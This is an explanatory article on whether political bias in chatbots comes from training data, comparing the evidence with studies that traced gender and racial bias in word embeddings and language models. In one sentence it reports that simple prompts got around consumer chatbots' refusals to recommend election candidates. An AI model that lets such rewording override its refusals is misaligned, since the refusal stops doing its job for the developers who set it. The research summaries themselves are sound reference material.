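# Does Political Bias in Language Models Come from Their Training Data? The Evidence, Compared with Gender and Racial Bias

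## What does it mean to say that political bias comes from training data?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn to produce text from very large collections of existing text. When researchers ask these models about taxes, migration or the death penalty, the answers often lean consistently to the left or the right, and in most published tests they lean left. A common explanation is that the models pick up this political lean from their training text. Researchers gave the same explanation earlier for gender and racial bias in language technology. It is hard to test for political bias, partly because "training data" covers several very different bodies of text and partly because researchers have not agreed on how to measure a model's politics.

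The Washington Post put political questions to six chatbots in June 2026 and sorted the answers by whether they argued for the left, the right or both. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, 80% of the answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 contained only left-leaning arguments. The figure was 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 40% for Grok 4.3 from Elon Musk's xAI. It was 50% for Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab markets as conservative. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93% of its answers and argued only for the left in the other 7%.

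Newer models do not all lean the same way. In October 2026 Convovo, a research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 to name one candidate to vote for in each of 479 US election races, and repeated the question three times per race. 林 (2026) reported in *AI也有政黨傾向？* that GPT chose the Democrat in 1,082 of the 1,111 answers that named a major-party candidate, while Grok chose the Republican in 952 of 1,038. Any explanation of where political lean comes from therefore has to cover both the common direction and the exceptions.

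### The stages of training

Developers train a chatbot in stages. In pre-training, the model receives text from a huge corpus, mostly web pages, and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The training program compares this prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that token slightly more probable. After trillions of such steps, the result is a base model that can continue almost any text but makes a poor assistant. Given a question, it may answer or produce more questions, since either could follow on a web page.

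Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example conversations, again by predicting the next token. Preference training follows, using pairs of answers to the same request, with one marked as better. Direct preference optimization (DPO) raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the chatbot to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

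The stages differ greatly in size. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) lists the datasets for OLMo 3, a model whose developers have published its training data. The main pre-training corpus is 4.05 terabytes, and the last tenth of the pre-training computation uses a more carefully filtered corpus of 180 gigabytes. The SFT data are 3 gigabytes and the DPO data are 810 megabytes. Someone who blames "the training data" for a political lean may mean the four terabytes of web text or the three gigabytes of model conversations, which would need quite different remedies.

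Some influences on an answer come from outside training. Anthropic puts instructions on political neutrality into the system prompt, the text that precedes every conversation on its Claude.ai site. Convovo ran its main test with web search on, so the pages that GPT and Grok retrieved could have shifted their recommendations in either direction.

### The data-centric argument and its rivals

In its usual form the data-centric argument concerns the pre-training corpus. It is a chain of four claims:

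1. The corpus contains more text that favours one political side than text that favours the other.
2. A model that learns to predict this text absorbs the imbalance, and its answers lean the same way.
3. Post-training preserves the lean.
4. A corpus with a different political balance would have given the model a different lean.

Where developers publish their training data, researchers can check the claim about the corpus by counting documents. Ceron and colleagues found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in every dataset they sampled. Absorption is less straightforward, because next-token prediction trains a model to continue a conservative editorial in a conservative vein and a progressive one in a progressive vein, so the model learns both voices. A lean can show only where the prompt leaves open who is speaking. Even then, a base model's answers depend heavily on the wording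 of the prompt. In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) found that the 7-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2 came out moderately left when they asked for its opinion on a statement and strongly right when they asked it to "please respond" to one.

There is also reason to expect models to absorb political bias differently from gender and racial bias. Ceron and colleagues point out that gender and racial biases can appear in pronouns and in the associations of names, whereas a political stance is a way of arguing about an issue. A model could learn the link between "nurse" and "she" from word patterns alone, but it is less obvious that it would learn opposition to free trade the same way.

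The fourth claim is causal, and it can be false even when the other three appear to be true. Suppose a company's post-training would push any base model to the left. The corpus, the base model and the finished chatbot might then all lean left, even though a right-leaning corpus would have produced much the same chatbot.

The main rival explanation is that political bias comes from RLHF. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the dominant explanation in the literature, and says that the people who compare answers for RLHF tend to hold Western liberal values and the model learns to match their preferences. Researchers disagree about whether base models already lean politically before RLHF. Developers also shape political behaviour on purpose. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes training the model to analyse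 opposing viewpoints with equal depth and quality. In the Post's test, Grok took an exclusively right-leaning position on trans rights, in line with Musk's public views. The Decoder reads this as a sign of deliberate intervention on that topic.

The gap between Gemini's 7% and GPT-5.5's 80% is easier to explain by choices of this kind than by pre-training, if the companies use much the same web text. The test alone cannot confirm this, because it compared finished chatbots and did not vary their training. Example conversations and preference comparisons are also training data, so a lean that comes from them still comes from training data in the broad sense, though not from the pre-training corpus. The two sources are harder to separate when one model learns from another's output, as The Decoder suggests may have happened with Grok, because a lean that arose in one company's post-training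 would then reach the next model as text.

Another rival explanation is factual accuracy. The Decoder notes that right-leaning positions conflict with scientific consensus on some of the Post's topics. A model trained to be accurate would then appear to lean left on those topics even if its corpus were balanced. The political scientist Andrew Hall makes a related point in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025), where he says that readers may not perceive a factually correct answer as neutral. Accuracy probably explains part of the lean, but it cannot explain a lean on questions where people agree on the facts but differ over values. Hall's example is the death penalty, which GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both argued for abolishing.

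The remaining rival is that the tests themselves produce some or all of the lean.

### How researchers measure a political lean

Many studies have used the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 propositions such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents must choose between strongly disagree, disagree, agree and strongly agree, and the site converts their answers into a position on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. Other researchers use statements from voting-advice applications, websites that match voters with parties by asking about concrete policies. Parties or politicians have responded to the same statements, so researchers can compare a model's answers with theirs.

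Another approach is to let the model write freely and have someone judge the result. Hall, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer put 30 political questions to 24 models, and more than 10,000 Americans rated the slant of the answers. Harrison reports that both Republicans and Democrats perceived nearly all the models' answers to 18 of the questions as left-leaning.

For agree-or-disagree statements, a stance score condenses many answers on one policy issue into a single number:

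S = (A − D) / (A + D)

A is the number of answers that support the policy, and D is the number that oppose it. The score runs from −1, where the model always opposes the policy, to 1, where it always supports it. Suppose a researcher asks a model 100 times, in varying words, whether childcare should be free, and it agrees 70 times and disagrees 30 times. Then S = (70 − 30)/100 = 0.4. The same formula works for a dataset if we count supporting and opposing documents instead of answers, so the dataset and the model can be compared directly.

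The score leaves out neutral answers. If the model agrees 7 times, disagrees 3 times and stays neutral 90 times, S is again 0.4, though the model has mostly declined to take a side. Faulborn and colleagues include neutral answers in the denominator of their measure, which would give 0.04. Some models also tend to agree with whatever they read, so testers have to include statements worded the opposite way and count agreement with those as opposition to the original statement. Ceron and colleagues used six versions of every statement and twelve prompt instructions, and sampled each combination 30 times, for 2,160 answers per statement.

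This much repetition is a response to earlier work that relied on one prompt. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, reviewed 12 studies that had used the Political Compass Test on language models and found that 10 forced the model to pick an option. When they dropped that instruction, all ten models they tested frequently failed to choose, and three of the four GPT models never gave a valid answer. Most of the invalid answers included a statement that an AI has no personal opinions. Rewording the prompt also changed the results. GPT-3.5 scored (−1.5, −1.9) on the compass when asked how it "perceives" a proposition and (−3.2, −4.4) when asked to "state" its opinion. Such shifts were larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump as the test's website placed them in 2020. Even so, the two models in the rewording experiment stayed in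 the left-libertarian quadrant throughout.

Newer work finds the same pattern, in which a model's position is unstable but its direction is fairly stable. Debevc and colleagues sampled 300 combinations of wording, language, answer format and similar factors for each of eight open models. Most models leaned left and libertarian on average, but instruction wording, language and answer format each moved the result considerably. They also found that a score at the centre of the compass can be misleading. Because their design rotates the order of the options, a model that guesses at random, or always picks the first option listed, averages exactly (0, 0), so a small model that doesn't understand the questions can appear moderate.

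If political bias comes from training data, it should appear first in base models, but these are the hardest models to question. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) cites work in which researchers stopped using surveys to assess base models because the answers varied too much with the phrasing.

The choice of test can also change the direction of the measured bias. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave 66 models a Swiss voting-advice questionnaire and found the familiar lean to the left. Barmettler then had leading models vote on 48 Swiss referenda, using summaries from the government's booklets. On the questionnaire, the eight models in the comparison agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with the centrist party Die Mitte. On the referenda, they agreed with Die Mitte 22 points more than with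 the Social Democrats. Eight models is a small sample, and the switch from a four-point scale to yes or no inflates some of the differences, but a model's position on the questionnaire did not predict how it voted.

Convovo's result also depends on the set-up. When the team switched off web search and listed the candidates by name, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, as 林 reports, while GPT did so in 43. The consumer apps also refused the original question, though Parikh told Сизов (2026), in *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів*, that simple prompts got around the refusals and drew largely the same recommendations.

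Even so, studies have found the left lean in forced answers, in free text and in ratings by readers from both parties. But a score from one questionnaire is weak evidence of how far a model leans, and a study that links such scores to training data has the same weakness.

### Correlation and intervention

A correlational study can find, with sound measurements, that a model favours the same policies as its training data. But such a study measures the data and the model without changing either. Ceron and colleagues, who carried out a study of this kind, call their result associative and say it does not establish that altering the data would change which policies the model favours.

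Other causes would produce the same correlation between a model's politics and its corpus. Suppose a chatbot got its politics entirely from progressive annotators during preference training. It would support welfare spending and environmental protection and oppose strict migration rules. If the web text in its corpus happened to favour the same positions, the correlation across issues would be high even though the corpus had contributed nothing. The annotators and the people who wrote the web pages may belong to the same educated, online public. The model and the corpus could also match because the positions of both are tied to factual accuracy. Comparing more models helps little when all the available corpora lean left, because researchers can't check whether a model trained on a right-leaning corpus would lean right.

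Researchers can test whether training text causes political bias with an intervention, changing the text and holding everything else fixed. Ideally, they would train two models from scratch on corpora that differed only in political balance, give both the same post-training, and compare the answers. A cheaper design is continued pre-training, in which they train a finished model further on left-leaning or right-leaning documents and measure how far its answers shift. If the two resulting versions answer differently, the text caused the difference.

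That would show that political text can shift a model's lean, which the data-centric argument depends on, but not that the original corpus gave the original model its lean. The added documents are usually concentrated, one-sided and placed at the end of training, whereas political text makes up a small share of a web corpus and is scattered among recipes, product pages and sports reports.

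## How were gender and racial biases in word embeddings traced to text?

Researchers first tested the link between training text and bias on word embeddings, which are much simpler than chatbots. An embedding represents each word as a vector, usually a few hundred numbers. A program computes these numbers only from which words appear near each other in a corpus. There is no post-training, and bias can be measured without asking questions and interpreting the answers. If the vector for "nurse" ends up closer to "she" than to "he", the difference must come from the text or from how the program processes it. Because there are far fewer possible explanations than with a chatbot, researchers could go on to investigate how strong the bias was and which documents produced it.

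### From co-occurrence to geometry

Many of these studies use an embedding method called GloVe. The program first counts how often each word appears within a few words of each other word. It then adjusts the vectors until the following holds as nearly as possible for every pair:

w_i · u_j + b_i + c_j ≈ log X_ij

Here X_ij is the co-occurrence count for words i and j, w_i is the vector for word i, and u_j is a second vector for word j in its role as a neighbour. The numbers b_i and c_j mostly account for how common each word is. Words with similar neighbours have similar rows of counts, so they get similar vectors. Researchers usually measure the similarity of two vectors by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

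A toy corpus with three neighbouring words is enough to show the effect:

| | "ward" | "children" | "engine" |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| she | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| he | 4 | 4 | 7 |

If we treat each row as a vector, the cosine between "nurse" and "she" is (8×4 + 6×8 + 0×1)/(10 × 9) = 0.89. Between "nurse" and "he" it is 56/90 = 0.62. So "nurse" is closer to "she", although the table doesn't record how often the two words appear together.

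Direct counts of word pairs can suggest the opposite of the truth. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) note in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* that "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", because writers often don't mention gender when it is the one readers expect. Someone who only counted such pairs would conclude that nurses are typically men. Embeddings can avoid this mistake because they draw on all the words that appear near a given word.

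"Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?" (2016) was the first widely noticed demonstration of gender bias in word embeddings. It used vectors that the word2vec method had produced from Google News articles. Subtracting one vector from another gives a direction, and the direction from "woman" to "man" was roughly the same as the one from "homemaker" to "computer programmer". When Bolukbasi and colleagues ranked occupations along the line between "she" and "he", "homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" came out at the female end. The analogies generated from the vectors also included a political association, pairing "she" with "feminism" and "he" with "conservatism". Finding out whether examples like these could have arisen by chance takes a statistical test.

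### The Word Embedding Association Test

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan provided such a test in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2017). They modelled it on the Implicit Association Test from psychology, in which people pair concepts faster when they find them similar, such as flowers and pleasant words. An embedding has no reaction times, so they used cosine similarity instead.

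The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) needs two sets of target words, X and Y, and two sets of attribute words, A and B. The targets might be technical and caring occupations, and the attributes male and female words. Each target word w gets an association score:

s(w, A, B) = (mean cosine of w with the words in A) − (mean cosine of w with the words in B)

The effect size then compares the two sets of targets:

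d = (mean s over X − mean s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over all words in X and Y)

Suppose the four target words have these similarities:

| Target word | Mean cosine with male words | Mean cosine with female words | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| programmer | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| engineer | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| librarian | 0.35 | 0.45 | −0.10 |
| nurse | 0.30 | 0.50 | −0.20 |

The technical occupations average 0.15 and the other two −0.15, a difference of 0.30. The standard deviation of the four scores is 0.183, so d = 0.30/0.183 = 1.64. That is a large effect, since the maximum is 2.0 (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan 2016, an earlier version of the paper). But if every score were ten times smaller, d would still be 1.64, because the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor. The effect size measures how cleanly the two groups of words separate, and it can be high even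 when the differences in similarity are tiny.

To check whether the difference could be due to chance, the test splits the target words into two equal halves in every possible way and counts how often the difference is larger than in the original grouping. Four words can be split in only six ways, too few to rule out chance. Caliskan and colleagues used 6 to 32 target words in each half.

They ran the test on ready-made GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion tokens of web text. They began with uncontroversial associations and found that flowers were closer than insects to pleasant words (effect size d = 1.50). To test for racial bias, they compared first names and found that European-American names were closer than African-American names to pleasant words (d = 1.41). They repeated this with names from a field experiment by the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan. That experiment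 had sent nearly 5,000 otherwise identical résumés to employers and found that applicants with European-American names were 50% more likely to get an interview. With those names, the effect sizes were 1.50 and 1.28, depending on the list of pleasant and unpleasant words.

Caliskan and colleagues then repeated everything with the word2vec vectors from Google News:

| Association | GloVe, web text | word2vec, Google News |
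|---|---|---|
| European-American names with pleasant words | 1.41 | 0.58 |
| The same, with names from the résumé experiment and the longer word list | 1.50 | 1.24 |
| The same, with names from the résumé experiment and the shorter word list | 1.28 | 0.72 |
| Male names with career, female names with family | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Mathematics with male words, arts with female words | 1.06 | 0.97 |
| Science with male words, arts with female words | 1.24 | 1.24 |

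The gender results hardly changed, while the racial ones weakened in all three tests but remained statistically significant. Caliskan and colleagues attributed the noisier replication to rare words, especially names, since the news corpus is much smaller than the web corpus. They had already dropped some African-American names from the original lists because even the web corpus contained too few examples of them. The evidence in this research was therefore somewhat firmer for gender than for race.

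They also found that, across 50 occupation words, the strength of a word's association with female words had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of women in that occupation in the United States in 2015. Text therefore contains a good deal of information about who does which job, and the vectors retain it. Part of what the test measures as gender bias is an accurate reflection of the labour market, just as part of a model's political lean may come from accuracy.

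### Text from different decades

Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018), in *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*, extended the comparison with employment back through the twentieth century. They used a separate embedding for each decade, trained only on American texts from that decade. For each occupation, they measured how much closer its vector was to words for women than to words for men, and compared the result with census data on who held that job.

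The census figures and the embedding were significantly correlated in every decade from 1910 to 1990, though often loosely. The lowest r² for any decade was 0.123, which means they shared about 12% of their variation across occupations. With the Google News vectors and employment data for 2015, r² was 0.499. Caliskan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90, equivalent to an r² of 0.81, but they used different vectors, occupations and measures. Averaged over occupations, the historical embeddings associated jobs more closely with men throughout, but this bias shrank steadily from the 1950s to the 1990s as women's share of the jobs grew.

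The fit was worse for ethnic minorities. Garg and colleagues represented each group by common surnames and compared the Google News vectors with the 2010 census. The r² was 0.279 for Hispanic Americans and only 0.065 for Asian Americans, which is barely significant. They could not study Black Americans because Black and White Americans share too many surnames. Names identify race less reliably than words like "she" and "woman" identify gender.

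They also checked whether the embedding merely reflected employment. They took crowd workers' ratings of how strongly each occupation is stereotyped as male or female, then removed from both the ratings and the embedding scores what women's actual share of the jobs could predict. The remainders still correlated at 0.81, so the embedding reflected stereotypes as well as employment. Occupations that people stereotype as more female than they really are tended to have vectors closer to words for women than employment alone would predict.

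Comparing embeddings from different decades also comes closer to a causal test than studying a single embedding, because the training method stays the same while the text changes. In 1910, "barbaric" and "monstrous" were among the adjectives most associated with Asian surnames. By 1990, "passive" and "sensitive" had replaced them. In embeddings of the New York Times, Islam was more closely associated with terrorism than Christianity was, and the gap widened after the World Trade Center bombing of 1993 and again after September 11, 2001. Other researchers have compared languages instead of periods. *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language are stronger in more economically developed and individualistic countries* applied the WEAT to embeddings of 82 language editions of Wikipedia and 75 collections of web text, and found the pattern its title describes. However, texts from different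 decades or countries differ in many ways at once, so these comparisons cannot isolate the passages that produce a bias.

Some researchers looked for bias in the data sets themselves, before any model was trained, rather than in the finished vectors. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Machine Learning Data Sets* (2020) draws on machine learning literature, linguists' research into gendered language, and a study of gender and class in the Victorian novel. But finding biased language in a corpus does not establish how much of that bias reaches the model. Establishing that requires changing the corpus and seeing how the model changes.

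### Removing documents and retraining

Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, did so. They defined a document's contribution to the bias as the WEAT effect size of the original embedding minus the effect size of an embedding trained on the same corpus without that document. Their main corpus held 1.4 million New York Times articles from 1987 to 2007, so measuring every contribution directly would have meant training 1.4 million embeddings. They estimated the contributions first, and then checked the estimates by retraining:

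1. They trained GloVe on the full corpus and measured how strongly the vectors associated science with male words and arts with female words. Ten runs gave an average effect size of 1.14.
2. For each article, they subtracted its co-occurrence counts from the total, which gives exactly the counts that GloVe would have had without it.
3. They estimated how the vectors of the test words would shift in response.
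4. They computed the effect size again from the shifted vectors. The difference from the original was the article's estimated contribution.
5. They ranked the articles by this estimate, removed those at either end of the ranking in batches of 100 to 10,000, and trained new embeddings on what was left.

The third step uses a technique from statistics called an influence function:

new vector ≈ old vector − (1/V) H⁻¹ (gradient with the article removed − gradient with the full counts)

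V is the number of words in the vocabulary. The gradient describes how the training error would change if the vector moved slightly. It is close to zero at the end of training, because no small move improves the fit. Removing an article makes the gradient non-zero, and H, which describes how sharply the error curves, determines how far the vector must move to bring it back to about zero. Brunet and colleagues kept the calculation manageable by holding the neighbour vectors fixed, which let them solve for each word separately. They only had to do this for the few dozen words in the test.

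The estimated effect sizes correlated closely with those measured after retraining, with an r² of at least 0.985 across two corpora and two tests. The other corpus was Simple English Wikipedia, and the other test compared musical instruments and weapons. When the bias reversed direction, the estimates understated the change but still ranked the batches correctly.

Removing the 1,000 articles that contributed most to the bias, only 0.07% of the corpus, reversed it, so that science was more closely associated with women. Brunet and colleagues also removed 10,000 articles, 0.7% of the corpus, and trained word2vec on the rest. The effect size fell from 1.35 to 0.11, even though they had chosen the articles for their effect on GloVe. The embeddings still solved analogies, a common check on their general quality, as well as before. Only 2 of the 36 batches of random documents removed from the two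 corpora changed the result significantly, compared with 38 of the 40 chosen batches.

It is easy to see why most of the influential articles affected the bias. Obituaries of male astronomers increased it, as did a list of new members of an academy of sciences, nearly all of them men. A report on unequal pay and recognition for women in astronomy decreased it. Some influential articles used synonyms instead of the science and arts words in the test, so a search for biased sentences containing those words would have missed them.

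This is close to the ideal experiment for testing whether bias comes from training data. Brunet and colleagues changed the original corpus, retrained from scratch with the same settings, and found that the measured bias changed. This was practical because their corpus had just under a billion tokens and an embedding takes little compute to train.

Their experiments covered gender but not race. *Cross-Loss Influence Functions to Explain Deep Network Representations* (Silva, Chopra and Gombolay, 2022) extended the method to word2vec-type embeddings and included the test with European-American and African-American names. It used sentences that Wikipedia editors had changed to make them more neutral, along with the edited versions. Two of the sentences with the most influence on the racial bias were definitions of Islamophobia and Jewish self-hatred, and neither mentions any of the names. In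 the embeddings, African-American names were closer than European-American names to religious terms, and these sentences placed religious terms near words such as "hatred".

Silva and colleagues then trained the embedding further, reversing the effect of sentences that increased the bias and reinforcing those that reduced it. In the embedding trained on the unedited sentences, the effect size for race fell from 0.53 to 0.02. This intervention is less direct than removing the text and retraining from scratch. They compared their influence estimates with actual retraining only on artificial data, so the link between racial bias and particular sentences has been checked less rigorously than the link for gender bias.

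### How much depends on the test?

Brunet and colleagues partly attribute the finding that 0.07% of a corpus can reverse a bias to rare words. A word's vector moves more easily when the word is rare, and many of the most influential articles contained "astronomy" or "hers", the rarest words in their lists. Since the WEAT averages over only eight words per list, shifting one or two of them can change the result considerably. The reversal therefore depends partly on which words the test includes, and doesn't necessarily mean that a handful of articles taught the model its stereotypes.

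Brunet and colleagues found matching shifts with word2vec and with a measure based on one by Bolukbasi and colleagues, which suggests that the effect is not limited to one algorithm or formula. But both checks used the same word lists, so they do not solve the problem with the rare words.

The WEAT also gives different results for embeddings of the same text. Results from the ten runs on the New York Times, which differed only in their random starting point, had a standard deviation of 0.12. Differences between research teams can be much larger. McGovern (2021), in *A Source-Criticism Debiasing Method for GloVe Embeddings*, used the same 29,344 Simple Wikipedia articles as Brunet and colleagues, with the same vocabulary size and vector length. McGovern's average effect size was 0.58 for science and arts, where Brunet and colleagues had reported 0.96, and 1.04 for instruments and weapons,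 where they had reported 0.11. McGovern doesn't comment on the gap. A single effect size from a small corpus is about as fragile as a single score on the Political Compass Test. The removal experiments are more trustworthy because they compare several retrained embeddings with several originals under the same set-up.

McGovern's own experiment gave biased documents less weight but did not remove any. This lowered the effect for science and arts from 0.58 to 0.46, a far smaller change than removing documents had produced.

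In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) raised a different objection, to the proposed methods for "debiasing" embeddings. Bolukbasi and colleagues had removed from each gender-neutral word the part of its vector along the line between "she" and "he". Afterwards "nurse" was no closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", because the operation had left most distances between neutral words unchanged.

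To measure the bias that remained after debiasing, Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words in the original embedding and had a program sort their debiased vectors into two clusters without any gender information. The clusters matched the original bias for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before debiasing. They also trained a classifier on the debiased vectors of 1,000 biased words, and it correctly identified the original gender association of 89% of 4,000 others. With a second debiasing method, which tries to confine gender to one coordinate during training, the classifier was right for 97%.

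This objection doesn't cast doubt on where the bias came from and, if anything, fits the idea that gender stereotypes are spread across the contexts of thousands of words in the corpus. But it does matter for interventions on the text. When removing articles brings a WEAT score down to 0.11, the association between the tested words has nearly gone, but "nurse" may still have the same neighbours. Brunet and colleagues did not run the clustering test on their retrained embeddings, so their results don't show how far the change extended beyond the tested words.

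### From embeddings to language models

There is strong evidence that static word embeddings, which have one fixed vector for each word, get their biases from training text. The causal evidence is best for gender, where researchers removed documents, retrained from scratch and got the change in bias they had predicted. Racial associations are well documented in large corpora, but the effect sizes vary more between corpora, and the causal experiments are fewer and less direct.

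These results do not necessarily apply to the models behind chatbots. A language model computes a new vector for a word in each context, and what it writes depends on the prompt and on post-training, so a stereotyped association inside the model may not appear in its answers. Researchers have since run experiments on gender and racial bias in full language models. The closest equivalent for politics that uses embeddings compares word vectors trained on censored and uncensored encyclopedias. Word associations are also a poorer guide to political stance than to gender or racial bias, because text that mentions "immigration" alongside "crime" may be arguing for stricter rules or against them.

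## Does changing training text change gender and racial bias in language models?

Researchers can retrain word embeddings dozens of times, but few groups can afford to train even one large language model from scratch. Most experimenters therefore start from a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training, and rerun only the next part of training with edited text. They need the original documents in their original order, which most companies keep secret, so they use open models far smaller than commercial chatbots. These are base models, so post-training can't affect the result.

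### Swapping the pronouns

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released the *Pythia* models, a set of 16, for experiments of this kind, along with 154 checkpoints of each. All were trained on the Pile, a public collection of English text. To test gender bias, they took the models with 70 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and returned to a checkpoint 21 billion tokens before the end of training. They repeated this last 7% of training with the same documents in the same order, but replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones. With the 1.4-billion model, they also did this for the last 21%.

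Biderman and colleagues based one of their two tests on WinoBias, a set of sentence pairs that differ only in a pronoun. One pair is "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design" and the same sentence with "he". The designer presumably made the design, so the pronoun refers to the developer in both versions. Since most developers are men, a model that relies on the stereotype will tend to get the "he" version right and pick the designer in the "she" version. Biderman and colleagues instead gave the models a sentence that names both people, such as a mover and a librarian, and asked whether "him" or "her" could replace "the librarian". Their score is the share of answers that match the stereotype, so 0.5 means no bias.

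The other test, CrowS-Pairs, matches each stereotyping sentence with a less stereotyping version. It measures how often the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotyping sentence, and a score of 50% means no preference.

The WinoBias score fell at every model size. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model it fell below 0.5, which means the model switched from favouring the stereotype to favouring its opposite. The CrowS-Pairs score for gender also fell at every size, most clearly in the larger models, which had started out more biased. General language ability barely declined.

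The two runs differed only in their pronouns, so the pronouns caused the change. It is less clear what the models learned from them. Once the training text has no masculine pronouns, a model may simply learn to favour "her" everywhere, which would move the WinoBias score towards 0.5 without weakening any link between gender and occupation. That can't fully explain why the 6.9-billion-parameter model scored below 0.5, because a blanket preference for "her" would not take the score that low if the test contains equal numbers of male and female stereotypes.

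### Editing only the relevant documents

Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, used a more selective edit on two versions of OLMo 2, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters:

1. They chose the test items. From the 783 WinoBias pairs, they kept those where the model identified the right person with the stereotypical pronoun and the wrong one with the other pronoun.
2. They matched documents to these items by searching the batch of training text just before that checkpoint for documents that mentioned the professions concerned. The pronouns in a document did not have to refer to the person with that profession.
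3. They edited the matched documents, changing "he" to "she" where the model had associated the profession with men, and "she" to "he" where it had associated it with women.
4. They returned to the previous checkpoint and retrained on the edited batch, keeping the settings and all other documents the same. For comparison, they also retrained on the unedited batch.

Training runs on identical text produced slightly different models, so Nadkarni and colleagues ran each version three times. They attributed the differences to noise from spreading the computation over many processors.

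| Model | Stereotype targeted | Sentence pairs | Documents edited | Tokens changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | Male professions | 82 | 12.1% | 0.6% |
| 1 billion | Female professions | 91 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| 7 billion | Male professions | 29 | 7.7% | 0.4% |
| 7 billion | Female professions | 18 | 4.5% | 0.4% |

Nadkarni and colleagues measured bias as the model's accuracy with stereotypical pronouns minus its accuracy with non-stereotypical ones. This gap narrowed in all four cases. The smaller model was more biased overall and changed more, whereas Biderman and colleagues found larger effects in larger models. The two results are hard to compare because Nadkarni and colleagues retrained the smaller model for 500 steps and the larger one for only 150.

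In this version of the test, the model has to choose a profession, so a general preference for "she" would not reduce the measured bias. The result is therefore better evidence that the association between gender and occupation had weakened. But 18 or 29 sentence pairs are very few, and the edits came early in training, so later training on the original text might have restored the bias. Biderman and colleagues partly addressed the timing problem by editing the text used at the end of training and testing finished models. Neither team repeated all of pre-training.

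An earlier experiment did train a model from scratch. *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models* (2020) describes adding gender-swapped copies of Wikipedia sentences to the training text of BERT, an older model that fills in missing words. The bias fell when measured with words such as "man" and "woman" but not when measured with first names, possibly because the list of words to swap contained no names. Editing training text may therefore reduce bias only for the words that are edited.

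Bias scores can also change after very little training. In *Language Models Get a Gender Makeover*, Thakur, Jain and colleagues (2023) further trained a pretrained BERT on Wikipedia passages in which "he" or "she" was replaced with a phrase such as "he or she". Training on ten passages lowered its CrowS-Pairs score from 57.3 to 54.6, and training on a hundred lowered it to 54.5. BERT also got worse at choosing meaningful words over meaningless ones. Its score on that measure fell from 84.2 to 80.3 with ten passages and to 78.7 with a hundred. The effect of ten extra passages doesn't show where the bias came from. The pronoun-swap experiments are better evidence because they changed the corpus the models had learned from.

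### How much do the matched documents explain?

Nadkarni and colleagues conclude that existing ways of finding relevant documents do not fully explain a model's abilities and biases. Their clearest evidence comes from a parallel experiment on facts, such as which city is the capital of France. For facts that a model had just learned, they replaced every document in the latest batch that mentioned both the country and the city. Accuracy fell, but stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above the score from always giving the most common answer. To stop the learning completely, they had to replace every document that mentioned either name, 17% to 44% of the batch.

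The model may have learned some of the remaining knowledge from earlier batches, or pieced it together from several documents. The matching was also imprecise. Nadkarni and colleagues had GPT-5 check whether the matched documents contained enough information to answer the question, and 10% to 61% did, depending on the dataset and matching method. Finding all the text that conveys a gender stereotype is probably at least as hard.

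Belem, Seshadri and colleagues (2024), in *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-Related Language?*, tested the co-occurrence explanation from the other direction. If models prefer "he" or "she" because of the other words in a sentence, the preference should disappear when none of those words is associated with either gender. To build such sentences, they scored each word w by how often it appeared within a ten-word window with each pronoun in the Pile:

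δ(w) = PMI(w, "she") − PMI(w, "he")

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of how much more often two words appear together than they would by chance. δ is positive for words associated with "she" and negative for words associated with "he".

Belem and colleagues picked 500 words with scores near zero and had ChatGPT write sentences that combined each word with "he" or "she". They made a second version of each sentence with the other pronoun, then removed pairs that sounded unnatural or contained any word with a strongly positive or negative score. One neutral pair is "We appreciate that he's here" and "We appreciate that she's here". They counted a model as unbiased on a pair if it gave neither version more than 1.65 times the probability of the other.

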